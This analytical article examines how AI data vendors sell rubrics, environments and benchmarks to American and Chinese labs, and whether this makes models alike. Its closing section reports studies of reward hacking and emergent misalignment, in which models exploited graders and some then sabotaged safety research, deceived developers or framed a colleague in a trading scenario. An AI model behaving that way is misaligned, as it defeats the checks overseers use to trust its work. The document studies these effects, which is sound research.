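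The evidence for shared experts is better. Surge's website, as quoted by ChinaTalk, offers "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". This is advertising, and "same experts" could mean Surge's managers, its engineers or the professionals who write the criteria. Still, vendors rarely present shared judgement as a selling point. ChinaTalk adds that a vendor barred from reselling an environment can still use what it learned from building it. If a badly worded criterion caused trouble in a copy of PowerPoint built for one lab, the vendor can avoid that wording in the copy it builds for the next. This improves the second product and makes its grading a little more like the first one's.

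Claims about these sales sometimes sound more certain when other writers repeat them. In January Kourabi and Patel wrote that they "think" Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that they "believe" its environments contributed a great deal to two of those labs' models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. By September Dagher was quoting the passage without either hedge. ChinaTalk cites Forbes and SemiAnalysis, which published Kourabi and Patel's report, so three articles on Surge's Chinese customers aren't three independent sources. Surge trained GLM-4.6 in the computer-parts shop environment described earlier, but anyone can download that model, so the experiment doesn't show that Z.ai bought the environment.

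### How solid is the $500 million?

According to Forbes, the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. The figure comes from industry sources' estimates, not financial accounts, though frequent repetition in later articles can make it look well established. It also covers more than environments, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that nobody has given a separate estimate for those.

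The known figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the total. Forbes reported that Chinese labs pay AfterQuery at least $50 million a year, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), and that they provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. At Mercor's June pace of $2 billion a year, 2% would be $40 million. That leaves around $400 million for Surge, Turing and the other vendors, which is possible but would require Chinese labs to be major customers of at least one of them.

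A Chinese estimate of the market is smaller. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖*, published by 虎嗅网, puts the core budget for advanced data in China at one to two billion yuan, or very roughly $150 million to $300 million. If that includes purchases abroad, the $500 million figure is either too high or includes a good deal of simpler work. We can reasonably conclude that Chinese labs spend at least tens of millions of dollars a year with American vendors, but the $500 million figure is still an estimate.

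About half of AfterQuery's $100 million in annual revenue comes from China, so it has a strong incentive to build products that suit both Chinese labs and its other customers. This reliance on China doesn't seem to have deterred investors, as AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*.

### Chinese labs that build their own

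Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026, gave a different account. According to the digest bayesiansapien (2026), he found that the labs tended to build training data and environments instead of buying them, because the data on offer was relatively poor. Dagher quotes Lambert's remark that China had "almost no data industry" comparable to America's, and uses it to argue that Chinese labs need American vendors.

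Because China's own vendors are weak, its labs probably both buy from foreign vendors and build environments themselves. Split evenly among six labs, even the full $500 million would be about $83 million each. A lab could spend that much on the products it finds hardest to make, such as those that need American lawyers or bankers, and still build most of its environments itself. In January, Kourabi and Patel also thought that most Chinese labs had only begun to expand reinforcement learning. Purchases made that early would have had less chance to shape a model, because the labs were doing less of this training.

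Large Chinese companies have since set up their own platforms for expert work. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, which pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task, such as drafting legal advice or working out whether a company is profitable. These experts follow Alibaba's or ByteDance's own instructions, which should make the two companies' rewards less like those used by Mercor's customers.

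China also has a growing number of independent vendors, which may create a similar overlap among Chinese labs. In September, UniPat, a vendor less than a year old, was raising about $300 million from investors led by Alibaba and including Tencent, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). Meta's stake in Scale drove Meta's rivals away from the vendor, but Alibaba and Tencent, which have competing models, might both own part of UniPat.

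Chinese labs have become stricter buyers. They train a model with and without a vendor's data, and stop buying from the vendor if the data doesn't help. This may lead several labs to keep the same few vendors. 虎嗅网 reports that some vendors also create public benchmarks, then sell labs practice packs drawn from the same source as the questions. Two labs that bought the same pack would share both the practice material and the test. The article describes selling these packs as one of the industry's abuses, but doesn't list the buyers of any pack.

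### What the vendors said

The vendors have said little in their own defence. Some told Forbes that they don't reveal who their customers are, and others declined to discuss their business relationships. Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not answer the New York Post's questions later in August, according to *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The vendors' silence isn't an admission, particularly because labs expect secrecy in this business.

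The dispute became public in early December. RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026) reports, citing Forbes, that the founders of Micro1 and Scale criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

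The critics have a commercial interest. Micro1 supplies experts to leading labs and competes directly with Mercor, Surge and Scale. Its revenue over the past 12 months was about $450 million, according to *Meet Ali Ansari*, Business Today's profile of its founder. Any American lab that left Mercor over its Chinese sales could become a customer of Micro1 or Scale. But Foody confirmed that Mercor sells to Chinese customers, so the claim doesn't depend on its rivals' word.

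His figure is lower than the 2% that Forbes reported for the second quarter. Mercor's growth alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If Chinese sales had stayed level while Mercor grew from $2 billion a year to the $2.8 billion it expected by the end of 2026, their share would have fallen only from 2% to about 1.4%. Chinese sales may have shrunk, or the two figures may cover different periods. Mercor still seems interested in the business. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese model developers as customers.

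Revenue share is a poor measure of how much training material labs have in common. One percent of $2 billion is $20 million, which would buy 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Surge needed only 1,000 tasks to improve a model noticeably in the computer-parts shop. Mercor's Chinese sales could be a negligible share of its revenue and still include enough tasks to affect a model. Those tasks would be shared training material only if American labs also used them, and Foody's reply, as reported, doesn't settle whether they did.

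The table grades the main pieces of evidence by the closest connection that each one supports.

| Evidence | Closest connection it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's named customers, from 茄子 | Same vendor | What each lab bought |
| Surge's advertisement, quoted by ChinaTalk | Same vendor, with some of the same experts | Who the experts were and what instructions they had |
| Mercor's coding environments for Alibaba, from ChinaTalk | Same type of product | A match with an American lab's tasks |
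| Off-the-shelf contracts, from Forbes BiH | Same type of product, with resale possible | A second buyer for a named dataset |
| The catalogue of Scale AI | Same product on offer | Any named buyer |
| Reported purchases of identical products, from ChinaTalk | Same product, if the reports are right | The product's name, and confirmation from a vendor or lab |

The missing evidence could be as simple as an invoice, a file name or a distinctive typing error that turned up in two labs' training sets. Vendors and labs have little reason to publish any of these.

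### A proposal to restrict the sales

Dagher proposes that the United States restrict such sales by extending its existing rules on personal data. In 2024 President Biden declared that bulk access to Americans' personal data by China and certain other countries threatened national security. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. The Justice Department then wrote rules that, for example, forbid data brokers from selling Americans' genetic or location data in bulk to Chinese companies.

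Those rules don't cover data unrelated to individuals. A rubric for a merger model contains no one's location or genetic data, so a vendor can sell it freely. Dagher wants a new presidential order and Justice Department rule covering "AI development services", including environments and experts' written reasoning. Under the proposal, vendors couldn't sell these to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to find out who owned the customer and what it planned to train.

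The rule would apply only to services designed to a customer's specification, not to datasets open to the general public. Dagher draws the line there because a custom service is legally easier to regulate than a document. The First Amendment protects speech, and Congress has barred presidents from using the emergency law to block "informational materials".

That line could miss the products that labs are most likely to share. Scale's catalogue consists of finished sets that the company didn't make to order. The public can't download them, so Dagher's exemption for open data might not apply, but it's unclear whether licensing one counts as a custom service. If it doesn't, the rule would stop Surge from building a new environment for Tencent but let a vendor sell Tencent a ready-made set it had already sold to an American lab.

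Others have asked for narrower measures. In October, the free-market advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy called for targeted limits on the sales and closer scrutiny of federal contractors with Chinese buyers, Townhall reports. Surge, for instance, has worked for the US Army and Air Force, and Forbes reported that it supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Tencent disputes the listing. The Republican congressman Michael McCaul has said that vendors wanting government contracts should stop helping listed companies develop AI.

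One objection is that data is too easy to move. Dagher replies that vendors have only a handful of large customers, whom they can identify far more easily than a chatbot company can identify millions of users. Existing law also offers whistleblowers 10 to 30% of certain penalties, which could encourage some of the tens of thousands of contractors to report illegal sales. The reply is weaker for smaller vendors. ChinaTalk describes dozens of them, with new ones appearing all the time. Contractors who don't know whose model they are training would also have trouble recognising an illegal sale.

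Critics also warned that restrictions could slow AI development worldwide and strengthen the few largest American companies, according to Forbes BiH. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that the trade benefits both countries because American firms sell expert work while Chinese firms offer cheap basic labelling and local-language data. It also warns that customers elsewhere would trust American suppliers less if politicians could force those suppliers to drop a buyer. A state newspaper can be expected to oppose a ban, but its point about trust applies to any vendor that attracts customers by serving everyone.

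The effect of a ban depends on how much Chinese labs rely on these purchases. If Lambert is right that they mostly build their own environments, a ban would do them little harm. It would also send more business to UniPat and other Chinese vendors, which investors are already funding. If Forbes's estimate is right, the labs would lose a source of expertise they now spend heavily on. China may impose limits too. Dagher notes that its commerce ministry has reportedly asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about restricting the transfer of important training data abroad.

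A ban would have a narrow effect on how much labs train on the same rewards. It would reduce what American and Chinese labs can buy from the same vendors, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still buy from Mercor and Surge.

### What labs have to disclose

Two transparency laws require disclosures that might show which labs share vendors. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they trained on, including those used for fine-tuning. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them.

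A developer can probably satisfy this requirement without revealing much about its vendors. The law requires sources *or* owners, and a lab that buys a set of rubrics outright becomes the owner. Because the summary is high-level, a lab might also describe its purchases by category, such as expert-written data from commercial suppliers. The law covers datasets, and it is debatable whether a simulated office counts as one.

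The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for these summaries covers both pre-training and post-training. But developers have to name private datasets obtained from third parties only if the datasets are publicly known, and can describe the rest in general terms. A developer would therefore not have to name an unpublished rubric from Surge.

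Neither law requires a lab to disclose whether a purchase was exclusive, or to identify products precisely enough for readers to match them across companies. Two labs could train on the same environment and both accurately describe it as "licensed data for workplace tasks". A confidential register would be more useful for finding shared items. Labs could give a regulator a digital fingerprint of each file they bought, and the regulator could look for matches without publishing the contents. This would detect identical files, but not two differently worded rubrics by the same lawyer.

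## How one vendor's judgement could reach several labs' models, and what weakens it

Suppose an AI model has to value a company, and the result depends on whether it uses the mean or the median price of similar deals. It could show both results, but Mercor prefers that it pick one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, explain that a banker doesn't usually hand in a leveraged buyout model with separate cases for the mean and the median. Another experienced banker might well want to see both, particularly if they were far apart.

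Competent graders can differ on a choice like this, so it is a good one to trace from a vendor into several labs' models. The labs could buy the same task, or different tasks that the same experts wrote to the same template. The vendor could apply what it learned on one lab's project to the next. Labs could also use the same judge model, or aim for a high score on the same vendor's benchmark. In each case, the labs can weaken the vendor's influence.

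### The same task in two training runs

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Sequoia Capital that the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own datasets, which it sells "to multiple customers". Mercor's sales page, *Off-the-shelf data*, offers "the same datasets used by the world's top AI labs". The catalogue has more than 50,000 tasks. Of these, 2,620 are listed under the name of APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of office work, and 830 of those are in finance. If two labs licensed the finance tasks and kept Mercor's rubrics, both could reward their models for the same valuation. Neither Foody nor the sales page names two labs that bought the same set.

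The largest labs may not depend much on ready-made task sets. According to Foody, mostly newer labs choose them, because it makes little sense for ten labs to build the same thing. Some leading labs might instead order 50,000 custom tasks a month from Mercor. If one of those labs also bought all 2,620 APEX-Agents tasks, they would equal about 5% of one month's order. Most of what that lab trained on would still be its own, though task counts are only a rough guide to influence, since a model learns more from some tasks than from others.

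Selecting tasks by difficulty reduces the overlap further, because labs whose models differ in strength will keep different tasks. Mercor looks for tasks that a model solves only once or twice in 16 attempts, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

Filtering can remove most of a dataset before training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, started with 10,000 public tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments and kept about 2,000 after two filters. It also changed some of the tasks, the simulated servers and the programs that graded the results. If a second lab independently selected a fifth of the 10,000, the two sets would have only about 400 tasks in common. The real overlap would probably be larger, because a task that is broken for one model is usually broken for another.

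A lab can rewrite a rubric even more easily than a program. It could reverse the reward by deleting the criterion for giving a single valuation, or by reducing its weight, as the second lawyer did with the lease rubric.

### Experts, templates and a pillow company

A lab that insists on exclusive tasks may still be paying the same experts as its rivals. Mercor claims the top five AI labs as customers in *Frontier data for frontier AI*, and says in *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* that the datasets it licenses come from the same network of experts as its benchmark.

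That network supplied 2.5 million hours of work in the second quarter of 2026, according to Foody, about as much as 4,800 people working full time. Single projects can be large too. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a recruit who joined a project where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists. In a group that size, one banker's habit of giving a single figure may cancel out another's habit of giving two.

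Templates and quality checks don't cancel out in this way, because they apply to everyone's work. Mercor has the customer's model attempt a task about ten times and scores the attempts with the rubric. Automated systems and human reviewers then check that the scores fit the task's goals. Foody wants the rubric to rank attempts as people would, so somebody has to decide at this step which ranking is right. If the reviewers regularly sent back rubrics that gave full credit for showing both valuations, Mercor's preference would appear in many customers' tasks whatever the individual bankers thought. Foody didn't say whether reviewers apply one standard to all customers.

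An environment can also contain norms that nobody wrote down as criteria. In December 2026 The Atlantic reported on Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer that Turing created for training AI agents. According to a summary of the report by the radio station WOWO, the invented employees have salaries, personal lives and disputes. They regularly burn out and rarely take time off, although the company promotes rest. Turing presumably wanted a believable office and did not intend to teach overwork.

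Burnt-out colleagues in a simulated office would affect what a model learns only if treating overwork as normal earned a higher reward, because training compares attempts at the same task and the colleagues are burnt out in all of them. Suppose the model has to schedule a product launch, and the grader checks only that all the work is finished by the deadline. An attempt that gives an exhausted employee weekend shifts passes, while one that protects the employee's holiday and proposes a later launch fails. Training would then favour weekend shifts, although nobody at Turing or the lab had chosen that. A lab that trained a model to imitate the successful attempts would pass on the same habit.

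The launch is made up, and WOWO's summary doesn't mention any lab that trained on Cirrus Sleep or any agent that picked up its habits. But two labs that bought different tasks from Turing could still get the same norm if both sets of tasks were set in offices where staff never refuse extra work.

Labs can prevent some of this by telling vendors what they want. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, a newsletter article by seanzcai, who advises data companies, describes labs that have their own environments and ask vendors only for material that fits the lab's specification. Such a lab could require graders to accept a later launch when the alternative is cancelled leave, or require both valuations whenever they differ by more than 10%. But a specification helps only with choices that someone at the lab thought of, and a lab might never think to write a rule about leave for a fictional company's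 workers.

### Lessons that outlast a contract

Mercor also offers its most important customers teams that are "siloed and fully exclusive", and those customers own the resulting datasets. Foody told Sequoia Capital that these customers still benefit from all the infrastructure Mercor has built. He also said Mercor developed much of its environment technology with the leading labs and is now bringing it to other companies, such as the legal AI firm Harvey.

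This is the closest documented example of lessons passing between clients, but Foody doesn't describe any criterion or standard of good work that Mercor took from one lab's project to another's. Much of the technology may also have no effect on which answers earn a reward.

Mercor's trouble with its own benchmark shows how a vendor could learn a lesson that affects rewards. In early July 2026 Mercor noticed that models were raising their scores by "scattergunning", its term for giving several answers to a question that has only one right answer. The rubrics checked only whether the right information was present, so a model that listed three valuations got credit if any of them was correct. Bennett and colleagues recount that Mercor had experts audit the tasks three times, brought in a judge model that gives no credit for a scattergunned criterion, and told models not to scattergun.

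After that experience, Mercor's staff would have good reason to penalise multiple answers in the next customer's rubrics too. Bennett and colleagues describe the change only for the benchmark. If Mercor did carry it over, part of the resulting similarity between labs' rewards would have arisen even if the labs had used different competent vendors, since few graders would reward a list of guesses.

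Mercor's particular way of telling a hedge from a brief note in brackets would be a better candidate for a common reward signal. Bennett and colleagues concede that the difference is often subtle. Their new judge also wrongly refuses credit more often than the simple one (a false negative rate of 8.0% against 5.3%). If Mercor used the new judge in several labs' training, the labs' models might all learn to leave out a reasonable second case.

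### One judge behind many rubrics

Labs can share a judge without sharing a vendor. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Surge, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives a detailed example of how much of the judgement in training can come from another developer's models. In the experiment, Surge trained Kimi-K2.7, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on 1,465 tasks about long professional documents. Experts wrote the rubrics, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini decided whether an answer met each criterion.

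A larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already influenced the training. It wrote feedback on an earlier attempt at each of 600 of the tasks. The first round used no rubric reward. Kimi answered each task without seeing the feedback, then a copy of Kimi that had the feedback calculated how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer. Training made Kimi more likely to write the words the copy favoured.

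The feedback round nevertheless accounted for most of the improvement on GDPval, a separate set of 220 office tasks. The average score there rose from 0.571 to 0.742 after the feedback, dropped to 0.703 after the first round of reinforcement learning and ended at 0.746 after the second. GPT-5.4 Mini also graded the GDPval answers, so part of that gain could reflect preferences that OpenAI's models share. The rubrics helped more than the feedback did on 100 document tasks like those in training. The share of answers that met every criterion rose from 11.0% to 13.0% with the feedback, then to 24.5% after the first round with the rubric reward.

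Two labs that copied this method could buy from separate vendors and still both train on OpenAI's view of a good valuation. But developers don't all choose the same judge. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a larger one, Qwen3.6-Plus, as the judge. For its office-style tasks, *Rufus-Air* used programs that checked the final state of a simulated server instead of a judge model. Large labs have capable models of their own, so they have little need to pay a rival for grading.

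A popular model can also influence rubrics before any judge reads them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors were fired for using AI in their training work. Mercor encourages its experts to use models such as Claude and ChatGPT when they fill a simulated company with documents. Foody opposes using them to write rubrics, because a model that writes criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them wrong. But he also described an AI "copilot" that helps experts write tasks and graders. If bankers at two vendors ask ChatGPT whether to show both valuations, they may well get the same advice. Reviewers could correct it if they don't rely on ChatGPT as well.

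Public tests spread a single judge's influence further. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash judges seven of the benchmarks in Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, and a lab that wants to do well on them has some reason to find out which answers it scores highly. There is no clear sign that it favours Gemini models. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Gemini models hold the top two places on AdvancedIF, one of the seven, while Claude models hold the top two on another, a test of reasoning over long documents.

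### A test that several labs want to win

APEX-Agents is the best-documented case of a vendor's benchmark that several labs use. Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues introduced it in January 2026, in the paper *APEX-Agents*, as a test of long tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to Epoch AI, the original version had 480 tasks in 33 simulated workplaces, which averaged more than 160 files each.

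Its standard of good work comes from a fairly narrow group. Mercor (2026) first surveyed hundreds of experts from firms including Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Cravath. People with five to ten years' experience at leading firms then acted out the projects used to build the workplaces. A lab that trained for a high score might therefore get a model that suits a partner at a large law firm better than a small shop owner.

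Several developers publish their APEX-Agents scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives 33.5%, up from 18.4% for the previous model. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page shows that Moonshot's score rose from 11.5% to 27.9% between two versions of its model, and LLM Stats' *APEX-Agents* lists a score of 27.7% reported by the Chinese company MiniMax. Publishing a score doesn't mean that a lab trained for the test, since a model that gets better at office work in general should also do better on it.

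Mercor does sell the means to train for it, though. Foody said that customers want to be at the top of "a given leaderboard", and that Mercor uses this goal to work out the number of tasks and the price. He also described a demonstration in which GLM 4.7, an open model, was trained on 1,800 APEX-Agents tasks with about $500,000 of computing. Its score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. A lab might not even need to buy the tasks. On its page about the benchmark, Mercor says in one place that the entire dataset is open and in another that the full set stays private.

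The newsletter writer seanzcai thinks this gives vendors a bad incentive. A vendor can write an unrealistic test, sell data for improving on it, then make the test harder once models do well, so that labs always have more to buy. seanzcai also argues that Anthropic pays little attention to fashionable benchmarks and that APEX isn't realistic. A lab that ignored APEX would escape its influence. But Mercor tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on APEX-Agents before their release, so Anthropic does not seem to ignore it completely.

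The scattergunning suggests that the common target may have made models alike, because the original rubrics rewarded this habit. When Mercor began to penalise it, some older models lost more than 20% on the measure of tasks fully solved, while most newer ones lost nothing. But Bennett and colleagues don't name those models or say what they had trained on. Checklists from any vendor could have taught the same habit, since such rubrics give most of their credit for including things.

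Other habits stayed very different. In the revised benchmark, the information that settles an ambiguous question is often in an old email or message, and models are told that they may find useful context there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched these messages in 93.1% of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, even though both did considerably better when they searched. This suggests that models can approach a job quite differently even when their makers compete on many of the same tests. However, developers had only just received this version, so the comparison can't show what happens once they train for it. Labs also divide their attention among dozens of benchmarks, many of which were not designed by any vendor of training data.

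### How much sharing would it take?

A simple model helps to compare resold items with shared conventions. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. Take any trait, such as giving one answer instead of two. Each lab's training puts some pressure on its model to show more or less of that trait. A share $s$ of the pressure comes from items that both labs use, and the rest comes from each lab's private items. For labs A and B,

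$$P_A = sC + (1-s)X_A, \qquad P_B = sC + (1-s)X_B$$

where $C$ is the pull of the shared items on the trait, and $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the pulls of the private ones. Suppose that these three pulls are independent and vary equally from trait to trait. The correlation between the two labs' pressures is then

$$\rho = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

A correlation of 0 means that knowing one lab's pressures doesn't help us predict the other's, and 1 means that the two match perfectly. If a tenth of the pressure comes from shared items, the correlation is $0.01/(0.01 + 0.81)$, or only about 0.01, because the private items account for nearly all the differences between traits.

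Now suppose the private items are different but follow some of the same conventions, so that $X_A$ and $X_B$ have a correlation $r$. The formula becomes

$$\rho = \frac{s^2 + r(1-s)^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

| Share of pressure from shared items | Correlation if private items are unrelated | Correlation if private items correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

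If the pressures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.01 means that two labs push in the same direction on about 50.4% of traits, barely above chance. At 0.51, they agree on about two-thirds. Weaker conventions can matter too. When a tenth of the pressure comes from shared items, a correlation of just 0.14 between the private items has as much effect as tripling the shared ones.

So shared conventions could matter more than resold items, because they can affect everything a vendor makes, including the tasks it sells exclusively.

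Resold items could still matter among newer labs if Foody is right that these labs prefer ready-made data. If two labs each got half their pressure from the same products, their correlation would be 0.5 even without common conventions. The correlation between one of these labs and a large lab that got only 5% of its pressure from those products would be about 0.04.

The weakest assumption is the correlation of 0.5 between private items, which was chosen for the example. Even if someone measured it and found 0.5, shared vendors might account for only a small part. Private rewards would agree to some extent even if every lab had its own vendor, because competent graders agree, checklists tend to reward long answers, and labs may use similar judge models.

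The model may also underestimate the effect of resold items because it assumes that shared and private pulls vary equally. Thousands of private tasks from many sources could partly cancel each other out, while a shared set that followed one template might pull consistently one way. If the standard deviation of the shared pull were three times that of the private pull, the correlation at a share of 0.1 would be 0.10 instead of 0.01.

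A lab can also cancel a vendor's preference with its own training. If users complain that its model never mentions a second valuation, for example, the lab can add training that rewards mentioning one. The share $s$ would also change during training, because tasks that a model always solves stop exerting pressure. Equal pressure may still produce different behaviour if the labs start from different base models.

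## Whether training on a bought rubric or environment changes behaviour beyond the task

Suppose two labs train on Mercor's finance tasks, and both models learn to give one valuation instead of two. If the habit shows up only in valuations, few users will notice it. But if both models also become more likely to give a single answer to someone choosing between two flats or two medical treatments, they share something closer to a character. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test a model on prompts unlike its training tasks and compare it with a control model that went through similar training without the reward in question.

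Researchers have run tests like this for skills and cheating, though often with weak controls. They have done much less on style and values.

### Skills, as measured by the seller

Surge, which sells this kind of training material, ran most of the published tests of whether skills spread beyond the training task. In February 2026, Mehta and colleagues ran several outside tests on the GLM 4.6 model trained in the computer-parts shop environment. BFCL checks whether a model calls software functions correctly. τ²-Bench Retail simulates customer service for a different retailer. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 programs, from grading coursework to managing servers.

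In June Surge reported a similar experiment with written instructions. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 prompts written by Surge's experts. A prompt might ask for a work schedule with rules that depend on one another, and each came with 10 to 40 criteria. After training, the model met 73.4% of the criteria on similar prompts that Surge had held back, up from 57.9%. A Qwen model about 60 times as large met 73.9% without this training.

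Both trained models also did better on the outside tests.

| Model and training material | Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6, computer-parts shop | BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| GLM 4.6, computer-parts shop | τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| GLM 4.6, computer-parts shop | Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, written instructions | AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% |
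| Qwen3-4B, written instructions | MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% |

After training, GLM also took more turns per Toolathlon task, averaging 33.2, up from 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to more exploring and checking. It became more consistent, solving 19 of the 108 tasks on all three runs, up from 10.

Qwen3-4B was trained only on single messages, but it improved most at following an early instruction throughout a long conversation, where its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. In an example from Surge AI, a user asks for answers of no more than three sentences, and eight turns later asks how to photograph the Milky Way. The model answers in five sentences before the training and three after it.

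Both experiments had limited controls. Surge compared each model with itself before training, so we can't tell whether the gains came from the experts' rubrics or whether the same amount of training on another vendor's tasks would have worked as well. Mehta and colleagues leave comparisons with simpler versions of the shop to future work. The Qwen3-4B results also come from a single training run.

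AdvancedIF is a less independent test than it looks. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* describes it as Meta's, with different rubric authors, but Surge says it helped Meta build the benchmark. As with Meta's own model, some of the gain may come from learning what Surge's experts tend to ask for. The MultiChallenge result doesn't have this problem.

There is little independent evidence, but it also shows gains beyond the task. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model on about 320 AdvancedIF prompts with Surge's rubrics. On IFEval, which uses a program to check simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the model's scores rose or held steady on eight of nine types of instruction, and the largest gain was 4.5 points. Meta, a Surge customer, had measured a gain of 2.9 points on MultiChallenge when He and colleagues trained a much larger model. So the skills probably do spread,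 though the largest gains come from the seller's own tests. The models and training methods also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to who did the measuring.

Surge AI also reports the widest transfer beyond the training tasks. It trained Qwen3.5-122B on office work in 27 categories, none involving software, and the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose by 5.8 points. The trained model ran tests earlier and more often, and made smaller changes to the code. Surge thinks the office tasks taught it to keep a goal in view and check its progress. Surge bases this explanation on statistics about the model's attempts and a manual review of dozens of them, not on a comparison with a model trained on something else.

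Every lab wants a model that follows instructions and checks its work, and a lab that bought comparable tasks from Turing would presumably see some of the same gains. Surge's experiments are therefore decent evidence that bought training can change behaviour far beyond the tasks in it, though they are poor evidence that the model also picks up the vendor's particular judgement.

### From exploiting a grader to other misbehaviour

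If several labs buy an environment with a loophole in its grader, their models could all learn to exploit it. How serious this is depends on whether a model that learns to cheat on a coding task also behaves worse outside that task. Researchers call such a spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

OpenAI found a modest change in behaviour beyond the training task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from the o3-mini family that learned to exploit the tests on programming tasks. The model grew more deceptive about its use of tools during training, while a baseline model grew less so.

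Later in 2025, in *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues trained models by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The training data were invented conversations in which an assistant exploited its grader, often on tasks that had nothing to do with computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, the models then exploited graders in new tasks, and some but not all of them began to misbehave in other ways.

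Anthropic reported a much broader effect late that year, in coding environments from the production training of its own models. It first gave a model information about possible exploits, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents (invented articles and papers used in training). Through reinforcement learning, the model then learned that the exploits earned reward. The resulting models cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to share their developer's aims.

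Others couldn't check this directly because Anthropic's environments and models are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce it with four open models. The controls went through the same training with the loopholes closed. Most of the models learned to exploit the grader, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, a model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. One small Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8%, and its control had also drifted towards misbehaviour. In one setup, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B behaved significantly better after training.

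Later in 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in a wider variety of exploitable environments, with no hints or documents, and found even less general misbehaviour. Both models tried to exploit unfamiliar graders more often after training. But they showed almost no misbehaviour on Anthropic's six tests before or after training, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed from the start. The researchers think the models learned a set of tricks without becoming worse in character.

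One of their tentative explanations is that a model that meets only two or three exploits, each of which always works, may learn to cheat in general, whereas one that meets many different exploits may just learn many separate tricks. A lab that buys environments from a dozen vendors would be closer to the second case, because it gets the mistakes of all of them. Yudelson and Ivanov concede that this explanation is hard to distinguish from too little training, and nearly all of their environments involved software.

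Jose and Stastny (2026) found the effect again in September, in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and hints about how to exploit them, and trained other copies on a repaired version as a control. By the end, the models that had learned to exploit the tests did so nearly every time. They also misbehaved clearly more than the controls in evaluations unrelated to coding.

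The training therefore does sometimes change behaviour beyond the task, but not reliably, and the effect seems to depend on the model and on what the model had already learned about exploits. The published results may also overstate the effect. A comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post mentions several earlier attempts that found no effect and went unpublished.

### Preventing the spread, or only hiding it

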